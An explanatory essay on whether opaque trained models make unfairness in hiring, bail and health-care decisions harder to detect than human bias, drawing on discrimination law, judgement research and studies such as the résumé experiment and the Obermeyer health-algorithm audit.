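# Human and algorithmic bias in hiring and risk decisions: does an opaque model make unfairness harder to see?

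## What bias, opacity and explanation mean in decisions about people

Employers, lenders and courts use incomplete information to decide who gets an interview, who gets a loan and who waits for trial in jail. Many of them now use trained models, which are programs whose decision rules a computer has fitted to past records instead of a person writing them by hand. People and models can both treat groups unfairly, and researchers disagree about whose unfairness is easier to find and correct. Some think a model is easier to examine than a person. Others think complicated models hide unfairness and should be replaced with simple ones. Still others think people are just as hard to examine as complicated models.

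In an invented hiring case, a woman applies to supervise a warehouse. She has nine years of relevant work, a two-year gap in employment and an address on the far side of the city. A recruiter reads her file for a minute and turns her down as "not quite the right fit". The company then runs the same file through a model, which scores her 41 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50. In a second example, a man of 23 faces a burglary charge and missed one court date when he was 19. A judge orders him held until trial. A risk model, given the same facts, puts him in its highest band.

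A fair rejection and an unfair one can look identical on paper. The applicant could ask the recruiter for reasons, but might get a sincere answer that is wrong. She could send in a second file that differs only in carrying a man's name (a paired test), but a recruiter who remembers the first file will recognize the test. The model will score both files, and a thousand more, independently, but its 41 points come with no reasons. The judge has to justify the detention in a way that a higher court can review. But a man in jail has no chance to skip his hearing, so nobody finds out whether the judge's worry or the model's risk band was well founded.

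### Three meanings of "bias"

In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a standard of accuracy or logic. In statistics, an estimate is biased when its errors tend in one direction, so they don't cancel out over many cases. In law and ordinary speech, bias means unfair treatment of a group. Writers on hiring and bail shift between these meanings, even though each kind of bias can occur without the other two.

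A recruiter who scores every applicant slightly too low after reading a strong file and slightly too high after a weak one has a cognitive bias. But if the files arrive in random order, the errors average out to zero and affect men and women equally.

Suppose a court trained its bail model on records from years when it sent defendants no reminders. It now texts them the day before a hearing, so more of them turn up, and the model overstates everyone's risk of absence by about the same amount. This is a statistical bias, but no mental shortcut caused it. If the court used the scores only to rank defendants, their order would stay the same and the error wouldn't put any group at a disadvantage.

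An employer might correctly predict that some customers will buy less from a Black salesman, and refuse to hire one for that reason. The employer's reasoning would be coherent, but the applicant would still lose a job because of race. So a finding that a model predicts better than judges do, or that recruiters reason badly, does not establish whether the model or the recruiters treat groups fairly.

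### How a model is trained

Training needs inputs and labels. The inputs are the facts in the file: years of experience, months out of work, earlier arrests. The label is the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, such as whether a past recruit won promotion within three years, or whether the police arrested a released defendant again. In the simplest models the program multiplies each input by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

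score = (w₁ × years of experience) + (w₂ × months out of work) + …

The weights start out arbitrary. The program scores thousands of past files, compares its scores with the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. It repeats this until the mismatch stops shrinking. The weights are then fixed, and the model scores new people. Larger models are trained the same way but have millions or billions of weights arranged in layers, so a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are accurate or fair. A promotion, for instance, reflects a manager's opinion as well as a worker's merit.

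The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as race and sex, known as protected attributes. Models in lending, medicine and criminal justice rarely take these as inputs, according to *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026). Leaving them out does not remove the information, because other inputs can carry it. Where cities are segregated, for example, a home ZIP code is good evidence of race. A permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute is called a proxy. Jung and colleagues point out that a ZIP code may also hold information that is legitimately relevant to the decision, so deleting every proxy is not an obvious remedy. In the warehouse file, the address could matter for the length of the commute, and the gap in employment could mean that she had rusty skills, that she had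 a child, or both.

Hiring tools built on generative AI make proxies harder to list, because such a tool can take in the whole text of a CV. Jung and colleagues warn that these tools might reward vague ideas of "leadership" or "fit" that put some groups at a disadvantage, without any explicit use of race or sex. (The recruiter's note in the warehouse case used the same word.)

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

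American discrimination law has two main doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the intent.

The second doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, where it had kept Black employees in the Labor Department. The best-paid jobs there paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four other departments, which were all white. In 1955 the company began to require a high school diploma for work outside the Labor Department. On 2 July 1965, the day the ban on racial discrimination at work in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted those jobs. Neither test measured the ability to learn any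 particular job at the plant. In North Carolina's 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In an earlier case about a set of tests that included these two, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed.

The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the company had offered to pay two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish school. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against the company. White employees who had never met the new requirements were doing the work satisfactorily and winning promotion, and the company had not seriously studied whether the requirements predicted performance before adopting them. The justices held that a requirement that shuts out a group and has no demonstrable connection with the job is unlawful even if the employer meant well. Employers could still use tests that reasonably measure how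 well someone will do the work.

*Griggs* is useful for thinking about opacity because the rule at issue was no secret. Everybody at the plant knew that the company wanted a diploma. The workers had to prove the rule's effect, and they could do that from census figures and pass rates without establishing what any manager had been thinking.

Courts now use a three-step test, which the law firm Hinckley Allen describes in *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. The claimant must first show that a particular practice has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that does less harm.

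The difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact matters a good deal for trained models. Analysts usually check for disparate treatment by comparing applicants of different races whose files are otherwise alike. If a model never receives race as an input, they will typically find that race had no direct effect on the decision. Jung and colleagues accept this finding as correct but argue that it misses the main concern, because a model can do unjustified harm to a racial group without using race. They regard disparate impact as the more natural standard for judging models.

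That standard is now in dispute. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied, particularly by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act. According to the Justice Department's summary of the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose, while a claimant must prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims remain available, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC may, however, withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. A proposal to rescind them went to the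 White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If courts adopt the stricter rule on causation, claimants may have a greater need to identify which part of an automated process produced an unequal outcome, and an opaque model could make that hard to prove.

A gap between groups does not by itself establish unfairness under either the older or the newer reading of the law. Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, use two invented cases to distinguish a gap from unfairness. In the first, a company brings in machinery that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. In the second, only age affects whether a parolee will reoffend, and the men and women in the population happen to differ in age, so an algorithm that uses age grants them parole at different rates.

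Loi and colleagues test for discrimination by imagining the same individual as a member of the other group, with the world's causes and effects left as they are. If she had been a man, a woman at the factory would probably have been taller and kept her job, whereas a woman up for parole would have been the same age and received the same decision. They count only the first case as discrimination and call the second "mere disparate impact". This is looser than the legal usage, which requires the effect to be unjustified as well as unequal.

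They offer the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for discrimination. A firm that needs a Spanish speaker may set a language exam, and a candidate who fails it might well have passed had he grown up Hispanic, but the firm has not wronged him. They add that even real discrimination can be defensible on balance, for instance if safety regulations required the new machinery and no other kind was available. The test is also hard to apply, because it requires knowing what causes what. The warehouse applicant's sex may have caused the gap in her employment, but nobody can tell from her file whether it did.

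### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque to anyone who cannot follow how it gets from input to decision, so the same model can be opaque to one person and not to another. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, traces opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine learning itself, including the scale at which it operates.

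Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. If the firm that sells the hiring model treats its workings as a trade secret, a court or regulator can order disclosure, perhaps to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Disclosure does little for an applicant who cannot read code. She needs an expert on her side, or at least a plain-language explanation. If the model has a billion weights, even the engineer who built it can inspect them all and still be unable to say why the applicant scored 41. The options then are to replace the model with a simpler one, apply a method that explains its outputs, or test it from outside without tracing how it produces them.

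People who argue about "black boxes" often have different sources of opacity in mind, such as secrecy or complexity. A short checklist that a vendor keeps secret is opaque to the defendant only until it is published. Publishing the weights of a very large model ends the secrecy, but the model remains just as complex.

### Explaining, detecting and correcting

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. A bail checklist might give two points for each missed court date and one point for being under 25, and recommend detention at three. The man in the bail file has three points. He or his lawyer can check the sum, see that the point for his age brought him to three, and argue that age should not count.

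A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards. One common approach makes many small changes to the applicant's file, records how the score changes, and reports which inputs seemed to matter most. For the warehouse applicant, it might list the employment gap first. Such an explanation can be wrong about how the model works, whereas the checklist is the rule itself. "Explainable AI", the usual name for research on these methods, is a loose term. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that covers any mechanism that gives details or reasons to make a system's functioning easy to understand.

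They also distinguish between observing whether a model is fair and making it fairer. A company can do either without the other. An explanation might reveal that a hiring model relies on ZIP codes. If the company then deletes the ZIP code and retrains the model, the name of an applicant's school may carry much of the same information, and the gap between groups may hardly change. A company can also lower the cut-off for everyone, which may narrow a gap, without knowing what in the model produced the gap.

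Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles that link explanation to fairness and found many of the claims vague. As a general rule, explanation is neither a precondition of fairness nor a guarantee of it, though some writers treat it as the first and others as the second. An analyst can show that a model meets a formal standard of fairness by comparing its decisions across groups, without explaining any of them. Some of the people a model affects can also consider it unfair even when it is entirely open to inspection, as the diploma rule at Duke Power was.

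They advise anyone who makes such a claim to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method is supposed to produce that fairness, and who benefits. The claim that opaque models make unfairness harder to see also needs to specify for whom, by what means, and compared with what before evidence can count for or against it. The warehouse applicant has one rejection and no other applicant's file to compare it with. The employer can review every decision of the past year, and the firm that built the model can change one line of her file and run it again. We have to compare what each of them can learn about the model with what they could have learned about the recruiter, or about a simpler model doing the same job.

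## How unfair decisions arise in people and in trained models

The recruiter who turned down the warehouse applicant read her file for about a minute, which is too little time to work out how well a stranger would supervise a warehouse. A recruiter in a hurry will often answer an easier question instead, such as whether she resembles the last good supervisor. Psychologists call such a shortcut a heuristic. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three that people use to judge probabilities and quantities. Tversky and Kahneman considered all three useful in general, but found that each produces errors in a predictable direction.

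### Shortcuts in human judgement

The heuristic they called representativeness replaces the question "how likely is this?" with "how typical does this look?". In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants learned that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the proportions should matter a great deal:

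odds of an engineer = (how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer) × (engineers ÷ lawyers)

Two groups of participants read the same sketches and gave nearly the same answers, although one group had heard that 70 of the 100 people were engineers and the other that 30 were. The first group's odds that a person was an engineer should have been about 5.4 times as high as the second group's (70/30 divided by 30/70). One sketch described a well-liked and able man called Dick and gave no clue to his profession. Both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. When participants had no sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

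Interviewers can make the same mistake. Suppose 10 in 100 applicants would do the job well, and a confident interview is four times as common among those 10 as among the other 90. After a confident interview, the odds of success are 4 × 10/90, or a probability of about 31%. An interviewer who considers only how closely the applicant resembles a good supervisor will feel much surer than that. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that psychologists who conduct selection interviews often trust their own predictions even when they know the research showing how unreliable such interviews are.

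Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Participants who heard lists of well-known men and women wrongly thought each list contained more names of the sex whose members were more famous. A recruiter whose last hire with a long employment gap quit after a week may remember that case for years. A judge will remember the released defendant who made the front page better than the hundreds who returned to court on time.

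In anchoring, people start from a number they have just seen and don't adjust their estimate far enough from it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

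In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether a random number could influence lawyers' sentencing decisions. Practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time (Englich, 2006, *Blind or Biased?*). They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told explicitly that the number was random. They marked the demand as too low, too high or about right, then chose a sentence as if they were the judge. Those who had seen the higher number chose longer sentences.

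In case some participants hadn't believed the number was random, the researchers had junior lawyers produce it themselves by throwing dice. The dice were loaded to give only a three or a nine. Although 79% of these lawyers called the result irrelevant to their decision, those who threw the higher number still gave longer sentences. A further experiment suggested that this was because arguments against the defendant came to mind more easily after a high demand.

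The effect can be large. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an earlier experiment by the same group in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded a sentence of either 34 or 12 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer for the same crime.

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, accept that anchors sway judges but point out that asking lawyers to throw dice is strange and might keep them from taking the exercise seriously. One of their own experiments used a more natural anchor. American administrative law judges read about a worker whose supervisor had fired her for complaining about his racial insults. In her testimony she mentioned a similar case on a television court show. The judges' median award was $50,000 when the testimony included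 the sum awarded on the show, $415,300, and $6,250 when it didn't. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that some judges may have taken the figure as a hint that the case was serious.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds a large average effect of about 0.8 of a standard deviation. The effect is weaker, and may vanish, for numbers that people merely happen to see. A separate analysis of 45 legal experiments, cited in *The debiasing paradox*, found that relevant anchors have more influence than irrelevant ones. A real prosecutor's demand therefore probably sways a judge more than a roll of dice does, and its influence is also harder to call an error, since the judge has some reason to consider it.

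Confirmation bias leads people to look for information that fits what they already believe and to discount the rest. If the recruiter disliked the warehouse applicant because of her address, her employment gap would look like unreliability. The same gap might pass as a career break in a candidate the recruiter liked.

Judges may also show confirmation bias. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) reviews research in which judges were more likely to convict a suspect if they had ordered the detention themselves than if a colleague had. *Heuristics and Biases in Judicial Decisions* (Peer and Gamliel, 2013) describes a less direct test, in which judges, lawyers and police officers rated 20 pieces of evidence against a murder suspect. Half of them also learned about another man who had harassed the victim for a long time, but this didn't change how they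 rated the evidence or how guilty they thought the suspect was. Peer and Gamliel count this as confirmation bias, though the participants could equally have just failed to think about the second man.

### From shortcuts to stereotypes

None of these errors necessarily harms one group more than another. Peer and Gamliel leave racial and gender bias out of their review because they regard it as a very different subject. They also describe a study of theft, forgery and fraud cases in a German court. The study found that judges and prosecutors neglected legally important facts, but that race, sex and nationality did not affect the sentences.

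Representativeness, however, offers a route from a mental shortcut to unfair treatment of a group. The economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2016. In their model, people associate a group with whatever traits are unusually common in it compared with some other group, even if those traits are rare in both:

representativeness of a trait = (share of the group with the trait) ÷ (share of the comparison group with the trait)

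In the case of the 23-year-old seeking bail, suppose that 10% of released defendants under 25 miss a hearing, compared with 5% of older ones. The ratio of the younger group's rate to the older group's is 2 for missing a hearing and 90/95, or about 0.95, for appearing. A judge therefore comes to see the typical young defendant as one who fails to appear, even though nine in ten do appear. Because this stereotype exaggerates a real difference, the judge can cite accurate statistics to support it, which makes it hard to argue the judge out of it.

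### Noise

Even judges without any stereotype can treat people unequally if they disagree with one another. Englich reports that experienced judges reached widely different decisions from identical case papers, which legal experts had helped prepare and the judges considered realistic and complete. Outcomes ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison in a shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in a rape case.

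This unwanted variation between judgements of the same case is called noise. In their 2021 book of that name, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat it as a source of error separate from bias, and use a standard equation to relate the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right sentence is nine months and three judges give 6, 12 and 18 months. Their average is 12, so the bias is 3 months and its square is 9. The average squared distance of the three sentences from 12 is 24, which is the square of the noise. The two squares add up to a mean squared error of 33, most of it from noise. In practice nobody knows the right sentence, but a court could still measure the noise by having several judges decide the same case.

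Noise can harm a defendant as much as bias does. According to a University of Cambridge account of a doctoral student's research on sentencing, the chance assignment of a case to a harsh judge could mean many more years in prison. If courts assign cases at random, the extra years won't fall systematically on one group, but noise makes group bias harder to find. When outcomes for the same case range from acquittal to several years in prison, an analyst needs many cases to detect a gap of a few months between groups.

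Some apparent noise may be caused by anchoring. In experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries, Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, and that the order of cases also affected the sentences. Anchoring might influence each judge in the same way, but if they encounter different numbers on different days, the result would look like disagreement.

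### How far the laboratory results carry over

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that this research makes people look more foolish than they are. In Berthet's summary, Gigerenzer objects that Kahneman and Tversky measured people against a narrow standard, probability theory, and set them artificial tasks, such as giving the probability of a single event. He also thinks the research emphasises errors too much and offers too little theory to explain them. He would judge a shortcut by how well it works in the setting where people use it. A recruiter who looks only for experience in the same job, and ignores twenty weaker clues, might choose as well as a colleague who weighs every clue.

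Defenders of the research have replied to both points. Kahneman later proposed that people replace a hard question with an easier one in many kinds of judgement, which gave the errors a common mechanism. The errors also persist when professionals work on problems from their own field. In Englich's experiments, judges were no less susceptible to anchors than junior lawyers, though the judges were more confident.

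Gigerenzer's criticism still partly holds. In most research on judges, they decide cases on paper, and Berthet rates the strength of this evidence as moderate because nobody knows how well the results transfer to a courtroom. An average difference between two groups of judges also doesn't show which judges were swayed, or whether all of them were.

A mental shortcut can come to fit its surroundings only if people find out when it fails. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people rarely keep track of how often their confident predictions come true. Feedback is even scarcer in hiring and bail decisions, because rejected applicants and detained defendants get no chance to prove the decision wrong. So even if Gigerenzer is right about shortcuts in general, a bad one could persist for a long time in these decisions.

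A well-known study of parole decisions shows how hard it is to settle such questions outside the laboratory. Shai Danziger and colleagues examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. Peer and Gamliel report that about 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of each session, and that this share fell to between 0% and 10% by the end, then recovered after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues concluded that making many decisions in a row had worn the judges out. Many people took this to mean that judges are harsher when they are hungry.

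Critics replied that the cases did not come up in random order. Prisoners with lawyers sometimes went first, and the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before it stopped to eat. Either pattern could produce some of the decline even if the judges were not tired. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* reports simulations indicating that the original study overestimated the effect. Tired judges may still be harsher, but the fall from 65% to nearly zero is poor evidence of how much harsher they are.

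### Four causes of unfairness in a trained model

A trained model's unfairness usually comes from decisions that people made earlier, either when they created the records or when they chose what the model should learn from them. Unlike a person's decisions, the model's are not affected by fatigue or by the previous case. Its unfairness has four common causes, and all four can occur in a single model.

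**Label choice.** An employer wants to hire productive people but has no record of productivity, so it trains the model to predict promotion instead. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 workers, 40 of them productive. Managers promote 30 of the productive workers in A and 20 in B, and nobody else:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 |
| Productive | 40 | 40 |
| Promoted | 30 | 20 |
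| Rate the model learns | 30% | 20% |

If group membership is the model's only input, it will score every applicant from A at 30% and every applicant from B at 20%. These scores predict promotion accurately, so an engineer who checks them against new promotion records from the same managers will find nothing wrong. The error shows up only when someone compares the scores with the share of people who are productive, which is 40% in both groups.

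A cut-off can then enlarge the gap. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 25%, it interviews all the applicants from A and none from B, although the managers had promoted some people from each. Arrests raise a similar problem in bail decisions, because they depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law. Obermeyer and colleagues traced racial bias in a health-care algorithm to its use of cost as a stand-in for illness.

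**Proxies.** Suppose the employer removes group membership from the inputs, but 80 of the workers in A live in the north of the city and 20 in the south, while the figures for B are reversed. If promotion rates within each group do not depend on address, 24 northerners from A and 4 from B are promoted, a rate of 28%. Among southerners, the figures are 6 and 16, a rate of 22%. A model given only the address will learn those two rates. With the same cut-off of 25%, it now accepts 80% of A and 20% of B. Removing group membership has narrowed the gap, but the managers' preference for A still affects the decisions through address.

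**Selective labels.** Records often contain outcomes only for the people whom an earlier decision-maker accepted. Suppose a court released 60 of 100 young defendants, and 12 of the 60 missed a hearing. A model will learn a rate of 20%. The rate for all 100 could be as low as 12%, if all 40 detained defendants would have turned up, or as high as 52%, if none would have.

The resulting error can favour either group. Suppose judges released people from group B only if relatives came to court to vouch for them, but did not require this of group A. If support from relatives helps people turn up for court dates and isn't recorded in the file, the released members of B will have a better record than B as a whole would. The model will then underestimate B's risk, even though the judges treated B more strictly. In hiring, an employer that has always rejected people with employment gaps will have no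 record of how they would have performed, so the model can only extrapolate from everyone else.

**Unrepresentative data.** Because training reduces only the total mismatch, a group with few files has little influence on the result. Suppose 30% of men with an employment gap do well in a job, compared with 60% of women, because more of the women's gaps come from raising children. If the training records include 90 men and 10 women with gaps, then 27 of the men and 6 of the women did well, or 33% overall. A model that cannot tell the sexes apart will give everyone with a gap a 33% chance of doing well, which is close for the men but far too low for the women. The warehouse applicant could have lost points this way. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool also learned from a sample in which most of the résumés came from men.

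Collecting more files from women would help only up to a point. With 50 of each sex, the model would learn 45%, which is too low for the women and too high for the men. To get both right, it needs an input that separates them, such as the reason for the gap or sex itself. Using sex conflicts with the rule against disparate treatment.

### Learning from snap decisions

A model can learn human bias from its training labels, because a label such as a promotion or a recruiter's click on a profile records a human judgement. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that it matters how much thought went into that judgement. People may act with more prejudice when they decide quickly than when they reflect, and a model trained on their quick decisions will learn the extra prejudice as if it were what they wanted.

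Their theory starts from the value *u* that a person would place on an item after careful thought. If the item comes from someone in the person's own group, the chance of a click depends on *u*. If it comes from an outsider, the chance depends on *u* × (1 − *b*), where *b* is larger when people choose quickly. Using illustrative values of *u* = 2, *b* = 0.1 for slow choices and *b* = 0.3 for fast ones, an insider's item has an 88% chance of a click. An equally good item from an outsider has an 86% chance when the person chooses slowly and an 80% chance when they choose quickly. A model that ranks items by expected clicks will put the outsider's item lower, and lower still if it learned from the fast choices.

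Agan and colleagues tested this with films. They asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a series of recommendations, each shown with the name of the person who had supposedly recommended the film. The researchers picked names that suggested a race and a sex, and assigned them at random. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

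Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender came from their own group, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Under time pressure the difference was 3.1 points, on a base of about 18%, and was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of people. The model trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher on average, compared with about one place higher for the other model.

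In a repeat with 753 white men, participants' preference for their own group was 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 points when unhurried, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Models still favoured own-group recommendations, by 3.3 places when trained on the rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on the unhurried ones.

Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the random variation and makes a slight bias easier to detect. Ranking also turns small differences in expected clicks into whole places on a list. If this explanation is right, analysts could sometimes find a bias in a model that they could not find in the people whose choices trained it. But this repeat experiment doesn't support the claim that haste makes people more prejudiced, since the measured preference was slightly smaller under time pressure. In *Automating Automaticity: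 Online Lab Experiments*, Agan (2025) registered plans for two larger versions with 1,600 white men in each, one of which cuts the rushed condition to one minute.

The researchers also compared Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts from a user's friends and learns from quick reactions as people scroll, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people said they put more thought into choosing friends than into reacting to posts. In the main study, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer and rated the posts they saw from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Among posts that users rated equally, News Feed placed those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In People You May Know, the researchers detected no such difference among 436 users, and their margin of error ruled out a difference larger than about 0.2 places.

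In India they studied 200 users and defined groups by religion, Hindu or Muslim. Posts from the user's own group had an advantage of 1.11 places in News Feed. They again found no clear gap in friend suggestions, but with the smaller sample they could not rule out a gap of up to 0.8 places.

This comparison fits the theory but cannot prove it. The two systems differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices behind them, and Agan and colleagues could not inspect how either one works. The measures of preference also differed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they rated how familiar the person was, which isn't the same as wanting that person as a friend.

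The American data also suggest that bias can build up as people and models respond to each other. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to. Those reactions can then become training data.

These experiments did not involve hiring, but Agan and colleagues include job applications among the things that such systems rank. By their account, an employer should expect a model trained on one-minute screening decisions to learn more prejudice than one trained on the decisions of a panel that read each file carefully. To correct for this, they propose that the employer collect considered ratings for a small sample of files, train a second model to predict where quick choices depart from those ratings, and adjust the rankings accordingly. Nobody would have to specify in advance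 which groups the quick choices had disadvantaged. The correction assumes that the considered ratings are fair, but a panel can be prejudiced even when it takes its time.

| | People | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Shortcuts, stereotypes, earlier beliefs and irrelevant numbers | Poorly chosen labels, missing outcomes, proxies and thin data on some groups |
| Consistency | Judgements of the same case vary between people, and with the order of cases | With fixed weights and no random element, the same file always gets the same score, so a bias recurs |
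| Scale | One person's caseload, though many people may share a stereotype | Every file that any user runs through the model |
| Records | The decision and sometimes written reasons, but rarely the impressions behind them | Training data, weights and scores, provided that someone keeps them |

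## The view that models are easier to examine and correct than people

A paired test is easier to run on a trained model than on a recruiter, who may remember the first file. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argues in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) that this makes discrimination by models easier to find and correct than discrimination by people. He bases the contrast on two studies he co-wrote, one of employers and one of a health-care algorithm.

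### The résumé experiment

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, office and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. An employer typically received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name, such as Jamal, and the other had a distinctively white name, such as Brendan. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a gap in callbacks across thousands of résumés would almost certainly be due to the names.

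Mullainathan compares the work to a covert operation. For months, the team collected job advertisements every day, faxed the résumés, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited for employers to call.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so a white name raised the chance of a callback by about half. The gap remained among the stronger résumés, where the rates were nearly 11% and under 7%, according to Mullainathan's (2019) talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*.

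The experiment showed that employers discriminated on average, but it couldn't show which ones did, because each saw only a handful of applicants and most called nobody. Even if a firm called both of the white applicants and neither of the Black ones, choosing two of the four at random would produce the same result one time in six. Asking employers couldn't settle the matter, since people can discriminate without knowing it and can also lie. Finding the bias also did little to remove it. Mullainathan notes that training staff to recognise their own prejudices seems to have a modest effect at best.

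### The health-care algorithm

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so many systems use a commercial algorithm to identify the patients with the greatest needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th.

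The algorithm did not use race, yet at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

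To find the cause, the researchers looked at the algorithm's label, a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An engineer who checked only those figures would have found almost nothing wrong, as with the model that predicted promotions.

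Spending is a poor measure of illness, especially for Black patients, who cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work. Black patients may also trust doctors less, or doctors may treat them differently. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts spending accurately will rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick white patient.

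The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. When the label was total spending, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black. When the label was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, the share rose to 26.7%. The second model predicted spending less well, and its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model's. The 26.7% was still far below the simulated 46.5%, but the simulation had sorted patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which can't be known in advance.

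Doctors could also have corrected the scores, because they helped decide who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of score would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors weren't wholly responsible for the result, but changing the label would have raised the share of Black patients much more than the doctors' judgement did.

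Mullainathan and his co-authors took their findings to the manufacturer, though they doubted it would welcome them. The company confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, and worked with them on a new label that combined predicted spending with predicted chronic conditions. Mullainathan put the reduction in bias at about 84%, and Chicago Booth at 86%. Those figures describe scores in the company's data, not how many more Black patients got a nurse.

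### What a builder has to specify

*Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2020), makes the general case that an algorithm has to be specified in far more detail than a human decision usually is, which gives an investigator more to probe.

Nobody can train a model without writing its label and objective into code. For the model that gave the warehouse applicant 41 points, somebody had to choose a label, perhaps promotion within three years. They also had to choose which past employees to include, which facts about them to use, and what kind of error the training should minimise. An investigator can examine these choices one at a time and ask why the label was promotion and not, say, the output of the supervisor's team, or why the applicant's address was an input at all. The recruiter who wrote "not quite the right fit" never had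 to decide what fit was, and she may not know what she was trying to predict.

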